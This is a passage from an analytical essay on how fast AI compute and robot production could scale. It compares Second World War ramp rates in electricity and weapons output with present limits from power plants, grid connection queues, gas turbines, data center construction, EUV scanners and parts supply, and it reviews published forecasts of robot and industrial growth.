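| 1945 | 275.0 | 0.97 | 37.4 | 37.7 |

Electricity use rose by 56% between 1940 and 1944, or about 12% a year. Industrial production rose by 89% over the same period, according to Carter's *Index of industrial production-all utilities*. Weapons output could grow much faster than either, partly because converted car plants already had power connections.

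Much of the extra electricity came from running existing power plants for more hours. Utilities build enough capacity for the busiest hours of the year, so many of their generators are idle at other times and can supply a factory's night shift. In 1941 utilities added about 2.5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity and delivered about 21 billion kilowatt-hours more than in 1940. If the new plants opened evenly over the year and then ran continuously, they would have produced about 11 billion kilowatt-hours. So at least roughly half of the increase came from existing plants.

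Utilities still had more than 9 GW in reserve after that, and average demand across the country rose by only about 8.4 GW between 1941 and 1944. Utilities need to keep some of their reserve for peaks and breakdowns, but its size helps explain why they managed with fairly few new plants during the war.

Linking their grids let utilities use more of this reserve. Early in the century, most utilities had few connections to their neighbors, according to Grid Strategies' *Making Connections* (2026). During the war, utilities in seven southeastern states pooled their power in one network and joined it at Memphis to a pool of five southwestern states. *Electrical Power*, a short summary of a War Production Board report, says that pooling kept expansion to a minimum and that the country never had to ration electricity. Homes used 44% more electricity in 1944 than in 1940, so the factories' power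 didn't come from cuts to household use.

New power plants were hard to build because they needed the same metal and machinery as the weapons programs. Utilities added 2.5 GW in 1941, about 0.6 GW less than they had planned, partly because turbine makers had so many other orders. A battleship needed 225,000 horsepower, or about 168 megawatts (MW), so the turbines for four battleships could have more than filled that gap.

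The main exception was hydroelectric power. In early 1942 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had 12 hydroelectric projects and a steam plant under construction or in design, with up to 28,000 people working on them, according to TVA's *The 1940s*. Federal dams on the Columbia River, which the government had begun in the 1930s, supplied new aluminum smelters, which use large amounts of electricity to separate aluminum from its ore. Primary metals, including aluminum, accounted for a quarter of the growth in electricity use between 1940 and 1943. The atomic bomb program took only about 1% of the national supply in 1945, despite its reputation for using huge amounts of electricity.

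### How many gigawatts the chips would need

American data centers of all kinds used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12% by 2028, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026). The world's AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If the trend continues, American AI data centers alone could need 100 GW by 2030, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

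One gigawatt of data center can run roughly 330,000 to 420,000 of Nvidia's 1,200-watt B200 chips. The higher figure assumes that the chips use half of the site's power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts their share at about 40%, which gives

1,000,000,000 watts × 0.40 ÷ 1,200 watts ≈ 333,000 chips

The rest goes to other server parts, networking and cooling.

The next table shows what happens if chip output doubles every year for three years. It starts from the third quarter of 2025, when AI chips were selling fast enough to fill about 17 GW of data centers a year, equivalent to about 7 million B200s. The table assumes that each chip keeps using 1,200 watts, chips use half of a data center's power, and no old chips are retired.

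| Year | Chips sold (millions) | New power needed (GW) | Total power needed (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 17 | 30 |
| 1 | 14 | 34 | 64 |
| 2 | 28 | 68 | 132 |
| 3 | 57 | 136 | 268 |

If chips use 40% of the power, total demand in year 3 would be about 330 GW. The supply of EUV scanners would probably keep chip output from growing much faster than this.

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If the country took the same share of the new chips, it would have to supply about 180 GW more power over three years. It now uses a little under 500 GW on average, so its electricity use would grow by about 11% a year, close to the wartime rate.

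### Waiting for connections and turbines

A new power plant or data center normally has to wait for permission to connect to the grid. The grid operator first models how the project would change power flows at the busiest hours. If it would overload a line or transformer, the utility has to upgrade that part of the network before the project can connect. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median wait for a power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. American aircraft output peaked in less time than that, 46 months after Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes.

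Grid operators study connection requests in the order they arrive, and filing one costs very little. Developers therefore file early, sometimes for the same project at several sites, and later drop most of the requests. When a project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. By October 2025, the main Texas grid had never supplied more than 85.9 GW at once. Data centers with a total demand of 143.5 GW were then waiting to connect to it, though most of them will probably never be built.

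Equipment takes time as well. The turbine times below come from Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025).

| What a project waits for | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Power plant: request to signed connection agreement (2023) | 34 months |
| Power plant: full wait for connection (2023) | 55 months |
| Smaller simple-cycle gas turbine: order to operation | 18–24 months |
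| Larger combined-cycle gas turbine: order to operation | 36–48 months |
| New transformers and transmission lines | Can take years |

A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of its gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam. It gets more electricity from the same gas but takes longer to build.

Three companies make about 85% of the world's gas turbines, and all of them plan to expand.

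| Maker | Planned capacity | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 GW a year by 2026, 24 GW by 2028 | 1.1 |
| Siemens | 17 GW in 2024, 22 GW in 2025–27, over 30 GW by 2028 | 1.15 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy | Twice as much within two years | 1.4 |

The first two are growing even more slowly than the stock of EUV scanners. Epoch notes that turbine makers' planned spending through 2028 is only several billion dollars, while AI companies will spend trillions on computing equipment. Like the toolmakers of 1951, turbine makers could probably grow faster if someone guaranteed their orders.

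AI companies could also buy other customers' places in the queue. GE Vernova's order book runs into 2028, and the company says only a small portion of it is for data centers.

### Ways around the queue

Many data centers now avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. When xAI's first Colossus data center opened in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site. It started some of them before it had permits, and they reportedly lacked pollution controls. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines arrived.

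Turbines based on jet engines are quick to install but can cost over 50% more than combined-cycle plants. They must also handle sudden changes in AI's power demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that developers, mostly American, are planning many on-site gas projects, but satellite tracking shows that many of these are still at an early stage.

Solar panels are easy to buy, and one proposal would power off-grid data centers with panels, batteries and a little gas for backup. By that proposal's estimate, a large site would take about two years. The main drawback is the amount of land needed. A gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometers, and because of nights and clouds, a 1 GW data center needs roughly 5 GW of panels, or about 150 square kilometers. Nobody seems to have planned a mainly solar data center of that size yet. The United States added about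 20 GW of batteries between 2024 and 2025, but they run down after a few hours, so they help more with evening peaks than with a cloudy week.

The cheapest option may be for data centers to use less power when the grid is busiest. If new data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% at those times, existing American power plants could supply another 76 GW of them, according to a study that Epoch cites. The cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours a year. If a gigawatt site costs $50 billion and lasts five years, leaving 0.25% of its capacity unused would waste about $25 million a year, far less than the cost of waiting.

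That makes it surprising that so few sites do this. Google has agreed to it in Indiana and Tennessee, but data center companies objected when PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed rules that could have made cuts mandatory. The 76 GW estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that every data center reliably cuts back on the hottest afternoon of the year, and no one has tried anything like that on such a scale.

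Restarting a closed power plant avoids most of the construction a new one would need. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart. Very few closed reactors are in good enough condition for this, so restarts can add only a few gigawatts.

### How long data centers take to build

The quickest way to open a data center is to put it in an existing building. xAI built the first Colossus in a disused appliance factory and had 140 MW running in 122 days. It began Colossus 2 in a warehouse it had bought nearby, and the site got its first large group of chips about eight months later.

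The table uses dated records from Epoch AI, which tracks sites through satellite images and permits. Times are counted from the first record of each site, when the site had no working chips. Work may have begun earlier, so the true times could be longer.

| Site | Type | First record | First chips (H100-equivalents) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Existing building | February 2025 | October 2025 (280,000) | 8 |
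| Google Goodnight, Texas | New | May 2025 | June 2026, projected (120,000) | 13 |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | New | August 2025 | January 2027, projected (310,000) | 17 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | New | January 2025 | November 2026, projected (990,000) | 22 |
| Crusoe Abilene expansion, Texas | New | November 2025 | September 2027, projected (740,000) | 22 |

So using an existing building saves perhaps 5 to 14 months. Some of the difference comes from xAI running turbines without waiting for permits, and the larger new sites also open with far more chips. Epoch AI normally assumes that a new building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and crews spend that time installing racks and networking. Even the slowest site in the table should take less time than the median wait to connect a power plant to the grid, and much less time than building a leading-edge fab.

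Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest site in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had reached about 946 MW, some 20 months after Epoch's first record of it. These figures count only the computing equipment, and the sites' total power needs are 20 to 40% higher. Epoch expects about four-fifths of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

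The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a factor of 2.3 a year, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, a factor of 3.3 a year. Compute per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which matches Epoch's estimate of how fast chip efficiency is improving.

One site can be built quickly, but three more doublings of chip output would require many sites. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch expects, should reach 2,263 MW of computing equipment in 2028. The 238 GW of new data centers in the earlier example would be nearly 90 campuses of that size. Companies would have to build them at the same time, with the same pool of electricians and equipment makers.

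### Is power the limit, or only its price?

Electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, and the heads of several AI companies have said much the same. But the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues that the country could build the gas supply and power plants it needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

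Epoch makes the best case that data centers can mostly get the power they need by paying more for it. In the largest data centers, chips cost about ten times as much as power. If the price of power tripled, their combined cost would rise by only about 18%, and a company that has already decided to buy the chips would almost certainly pay that. American power supply stayed flat for decades, but real electricity prices did too, which suggests that demand was not growing. Epoch expects power shortages to delay data centers by months rather than years.

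This argument is convincing for the demand Epoch has in mind, about 100 GW in the United States by 2030. Spread over four or five years, that would raise the country's peak capacity by only 2 to 3% a year. But the United States had perhaps 22 GW of AI data centers at the end of 2025, so reaching 100 GW five years later means growing about 35% a year. AI chip sales, measured in watts, have recently been doubling each year.

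Three more doublings would be much harder to power. From 2026 to 2028, GE Vernova and Siemens plan to make about 140 GW of turbines, if GE Vernova's output rises evenly. Grid planners count on only about 80% of gas capacity at peak times, which leaves 112 GW. Adding the 76 GW from flexible running gives 188 GW, just above the 180 GW the United States would need. AI companies would have to buy every turbine from both makers, including those that other countries have ordered, and many delivered in 2028 would not be running until later. Solar panels and Mitsubishi's turbines would help, but money alone probably couldn't bring all of this into operation on time.

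Power would then become a physical limit at about the same time as EUV scanners, toward the end of 2028. The power limit is easier to get around because there are several ways to generate electricity. Developers can also build abroad. Gulf states are offering energy and capital, and China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025 alone, though American export controls restrict which chips can go there.

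### Which wartime measures could work again

Running data centers flexibly is the closest modern equivalent of what utilities did in 1941, because both use generators that stand idle outside the busiest hours. The Texas grid left 42% of its capacity unused for half of 2024, so there is still a lot of idle capacity to use. Wartime factories helped by running at night. Data centers already run day and night, so they would have to stop during peak hours instead.

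The government could also bring back wartime priorities by using the Defense Production Act to put AI projects first in line for turbines and transformers, as it did for vaccine supplies in 2020. Three large grid operators have already proposed letting the most viable or most needed projects skip the connection queue. Works in Progress favors auctioning places in the queue instead, on the grounds that developers know better than officials which projects will succeed. Either method could save years of paperwork and studies, but the utility would still have to build any missing lines.

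Texas partly avoids the wait for grid upgrades by letting a new power plant connect before they are finished, as long as the plant agrees to shut down when the lines are full. Other grids offer the same deal, but plants that take it lose the payments for being available at peak times, so most developers prefer to wait. A government that wanted plants connected sooner could replace those payments.

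Linking grids would probably add less than it did in the 1940s, because most American utilities already share power with their neighbors. New dams are hardly an option either. The nearest equivalent is nuclear power. Data center operators have signed conditional agreements for 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but few of these reactors are likely to run before the 2030s. The Columbia River dams were ready for the aluminum smelters only because the government had started building them years before the war.

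## Projections that use wartime ramp rates

A forecaster can take a growth rate from a past emergency and apply it to a new product without working through the details of fabs, packaging and power. Epoch AI has done this for robots. Several other well-known projections mention the Manhattan Project or wartime car factories, but their growth rates come from other data.

### Growth before and after a demand shock

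Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that buyers want far more of them than factories can make. To estimate how production would respond, they compared the annual multipliers of six products before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column divides the multiplier after the rise by the one before it.

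| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| First-person-view drones, worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

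They conclude that, in the most comparable cases, a shock multiplies the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. For example, output of four-legged robots has been doubling every 10 months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. After a shock, it would grow 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or double every five to seven months.

Rubber and drones fall outside the range. Rubber production sped up far more, but that industry started from almost nothing. Leaving out drones is harder to justify, because they are the closest thing in the table to robots. Their speed-up was only 1.2, though that figure is for the whole world, and Ukraine's own purchases grew much faster.

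The results also depend on which years the averages cover. American tank output rose from 309 in 1940 to 29,497 in 1943, an average of 4.6-fold a year, so the 4.47 in the table is probably an average over the same period. Output grew at least 12-fold in the first of those years but only 1.2-fold in the last, so a projection that applied the average rate to 1943 would have been far too high.

### Checking the rule against factories and parts

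Denain and Rivière then suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027. They expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoid robots a year by then, with output growing about 2.5-fold a year. Their rule gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

To check this, they asked what it would take to make that many robots with ordinary human engineers and managers in charge. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, so companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Making ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, as much as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Building the plants would take around 40,000 construction workers and running them would take up to 120,000 people, which seems manageable.

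Parts are a bigger problem. Each humanoid needs about six planetary reducers, a type of precise gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold under a demand shock.

After this check, they settled on lower numbers for humanoids and four-legged robots. The last two columns below follow from the study's own figures.

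| Product | Growth before the shock | Output, end of 2027 | Plausible output, end of 2030 | Annual multiplier | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 2.5× | 0.2 million | 5–10 million | 2.9–3.7 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Four-legged robots | 2.3× | 0.5 million | 8–15 million | 2.5–3.1 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Drones | 1.3× | About 26 million | 100–500 million | 1.6–2.7 | 1.2–2.1 |

The two fast-growing products speed up less than the rule predicts. Humanoids are the most useful comparison because their assumed growth rate before the shock matches the current growth rate of AI compute. The study calls 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030, but output would reach about 3.2 million a year if it kept growing 2.5 times a year without the shock. Drones can speed up more, partly because they start from slower growth and need fewer purpose-built factories.

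Chips would probably do worse on the same check. Denain and Rivière point out that reducers need precision in micrometers rather than nanometers and can be made without cleanrooms.

### The same rule applied to AI compute

| | Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 2.5 | 9.1 months | 16× |
| Trend × 1.4 | 3.5 | 6.6 months | 43× |
| Trend × 2.2 | 5.5 | 4.9 months | 166× |

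These numbers follow from the rule, but it's doubtful that the rule applies to AI compute. Output of five of the six products in the original table was growing by less than a third a year before the shock. Slow-growing industries often have idle capacity or weak demand, so extra orders can speed them up a lot. An industry whose output already doubles every nine months has probably used most of the easy ways to grow faster. American tank production is the only case that was already growing as fast as AI compute before the shock, and it was then a few hundred tanks a year.

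AI chips have also already had a demand shock, after the release of ChatGPT, so the current 2.5-fold growth is better compared with the multipliers after a shock than with those before it. By that comparison, AI compute is already growing almost as fast as wartime fighter production did. But some of this growth comes from better chips, and physical output, measured in watts, has only about doubled each year.

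The supply of EUV scanners is a more direct test. If compute per watt keeps rising 1.4-fold a year, chip output measured in watts must grow 2.5-fold a year for compute to grow 3.5-fold, and 3.9-fold a year for compute to grow 5.5-fold. If manufacturers were making enough chips in the third quarter of 2026 to fill 34 gigawatts of data centers a year, two years later they would have to make enough for about 210 gigawatts a year at the lower rate or 520 at the higher. ASML's planned scanners could then support roughly 150 to 300 gigawatts a year, even if they were used only for AI chips and their memory. So the lower rate might be possible for two years, but the higher one would not. Neither could last a third year unless ASML expanded much faster than it plans to.

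### A national project that pools chips

Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. This one would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and 500 times the size of the largest at the time.

They assume that the government starts the project, brings private companies' AI chips under it and spends the same share of national output as the Apollo program did at its peak. That would be 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year. Over three years, this money would buy enough chips for

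0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Here 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware, and 1.3 is the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. One dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. The final 2 accounts for chips running twice as fast with less precise numbers. Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American companies, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure lies between the two results.

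Neither calculation involves a production ramp, because Nvidia was already on course to sell about this many chips. The project's lead would come mainly from pooling those chips, which would give it four to five times as much compute as the largest existing project. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would bring AI training forward by about a year, and the full project by about two. They use the Manhattan Project as a guide to spending and to the government's power to put its own orders first, but they don't take a growth rate from it.

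So far, chip sales have run well ahead of this estimate. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If three-quarters of these were in the United States and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the country passed 27 million in the second half of 2026, more than a year earlier than estimated. But the chips remained spread among many owners.

Berg and Ho were probably too optimistic about power. They calculate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants that companies already planned to open in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority for equipment, or take electricity from nearby plants. But at the 1,275 watts per chip that they use for current servers, plus 10% for cooling and other losses, 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts. Better chips might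 halve that by 2027. They seem to get the rest of the reduction by assuming that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed uses only 40% of its peak power, when in practice it uses most of its peak power. Without that assumption, their estimate rises to about 18.5 gigawatts.

That would be hard to supply at one site. Epoch expects the largest campus to have about 2.3 gigawatts of computing equipment in 2028. Berg and Ho chose a single site as the hardest case, and splitting the run between several sites would help. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, and that developers would need time for smaller test runs before attempting a run this large.

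### Could car factories make a billion robots?

The war comes up most often in debates about robots because carmakers switched to making planes and tanks within a few years. The best-known estimate is in *How quickly could robots scale up?* by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If factories made half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would produce roughly a billion robots a year. Todd thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years.

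The wartime example supports only the idea that car factories can switch products. The figure of a billion robots a year comes from the weight of cars, and the five-year timeline isn't based on any production record. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years would require output to grow tenfold every year. American tank output grew less than half as fast between 1940 and 1943.

Weight is also a poor guide to what a factory can make. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory could produce about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, while a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would give about 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. A billion robots would also need about 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. Todd presents his numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates and says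 growth could take much longer without the car factories. With yearly doubling, reaching a billion robots would take 17 years.

These figures also influenced *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario of rapid AI progress. In it, a superintelligent AI runs special industrial zones in 2028 and directs human builders through their phones and smart glasses. By the end of that year the zones make a million robots a month, more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030 with human managers. In the scenario's other ending, the US president pools chips much as Berg and Ho describe, which raises one company's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50% without any new production.

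In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, draws an analogy to Willow Run. The plant was building a bomber an hour about three years after the government's request, so perhaps a superintelligence could manage a similar change in one year. Alexander is skeptical of this, and refers readers to Todd for the robot numbers. Willow Run is also a favorable example, since the Higgins plant failed.

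Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar growth rate without wartime data. It estimates that once AI can do all physical work, the number of robots could double in about a year. One method divides the value of physical capital by yearly output. For American manufacturing in 2022, the ratio was about two, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night and managing them better could cut that to one year.

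The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this to between one and two years because growth at that speed would require new factories, then reduce it to about a year because AI would also take over the planning. They describe the work as a rough research note. For historical comparison, they use solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers doubled about every two years in peacetime.

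### Growth limits from input-output tables

Damon Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. An entry might show how much electricity a smelter needs to make a dollar's worth of aluminum. Other tables list each industry's buildings and machines and how quickly they wear out.

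If machines do all the work and people consume nothing, the economy can put everything it makes back into growth. In a simple economy with one product, the maximum growth rate is

*g* = yearly output, after replacing worn-out equipment ÷ value of all equipment

and the doubling time is ln 2 / *g*. With hundreds of industries, the calculation finds the mix in which all of them can grow at the same highest rate. Economists call this the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. The table adds one restriction at a time, with every factory running around the clock.

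| Restriction added | Growth rate per year | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (robots cost nothing) | 0.85 | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 2.2 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 2.0 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.8 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 1.4 | 26 months |

The only wartime element is the assumption that factories run day and night. Even the highest multiplier in the table is slightly lower than the current growth of AI compute. A small industry can grow faster than the economy as a whole because it can take workers, materials and machines from other industries.

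Today's economy also can't grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift toward making machines across 71 industries while keeping consumption at its current level. In the model, production of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity is the slowest of the industries that matter most for growth, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. Its output can't double within the first two years under any of the paper's assumptions. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that the first doubling takes about four years and the second another two.

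At first, an economy run entirely by robots would not expand its electricity supply much faster than the wartime United States did. Its supply would double in four years, which is growth of 19% a year, compared with about 12% a year from 1940 to 1944.

The model is less useful for chips. It groups thousands of products into a few hundred industries at most, which is too coarse to show that ASML makes every EUV scanner and Zeiss makes all the mirrors. In the model, output of chipmaking equipment can rise in proportion to the industry's inputs. The real limits for chips are probably tighter than that, at least until robots or AI can do the work of the specialists at the two companies.

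### If AI ran the factories

People managed all the wartime plants, and advanced AI might do much better. Todd guesses that a superintelligence could expand production 2 to 10 times as fast as people have. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold even before robots replace workers. They expect a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run companies and another doubling as office workers move to manual jobs.

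Wartime records give this argument some support. Aircraft companies couldn't find enough experienced managers for their new plants, and Ford had to redo 30,000 drawings before building the B-24. Companies could run copies of a good AI manager at every plant, and AI could guide new workers through each step. Boeing's Seattle plant cut the labor needed for each B-17 by a factor of nine, largely through better organization. But that took three years and started from inefficient methods that modern fabs don't use. More productive workers also add little in a fab where machines limit output.

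AI would find it harder to shorten the time that new equipment takes to become useful. *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows why this matters more as growth speeds up. Suppose each dollar of equipment makes *a* dollars of new equipment a year, and that new equipment starts working after a lag of *L* years. Growth then settles at the rate *g* that satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*g* × *L*)

The next table starts with *a* = 0.8, close to the figure for an automated economy, and then shows what would happen if AI made all equipment ten times as productive.

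| Lag | Annual multiplier, *a* = 0.8 | Annual multiplier, *a* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 11 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The improvement speeds up growth greatly if the lag is six months, but with a two-year lag, growth rises only from 1.5 to 2.8 times a year. A fab that takes three to five years to reach full output has an average lag of roughly two years, because the builder spends the money gradually.

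AI could also reduce the lags. The series assumes that AI would eliminate permit delays and keep crews working around the clock. Some waits would remain, such as for concrete to harden and for a new fab to raise its yield. A wafer spends three to four months in a fab, so an AI that needed one round of tests instead of three could save six to eight months, though it would still have to wait for the first wafers to come out.

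In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy Lee disagree about how much AI could learn without this kind of practice. Lee points out that fab workers know many things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing defects. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. He also expects the step from a working prototype of a humanlike robot to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones to take 10 to 20 years; delivery robots that worked well six years ago still aren't everywhere.

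Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip production limits them. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She thinks AI will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand its own physical infrastructure within ten years, while Lee gives that less than a 10% chance within twenty. Her argument is stronger for knowledge that workers already have than for problems nobody has solved yet, because each attempt in a fab takes months.

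For forecasts of AI compute, when AI becomes able to run a factory better than people matters as much as the outcome of this dispute. Such an AI can't speed up construction of the fabs and power plants that companies have to build before it exists. Until then, weaker AI tools may help with design and planning, but the relevant growth rates are mostly those that human managers can achieve.
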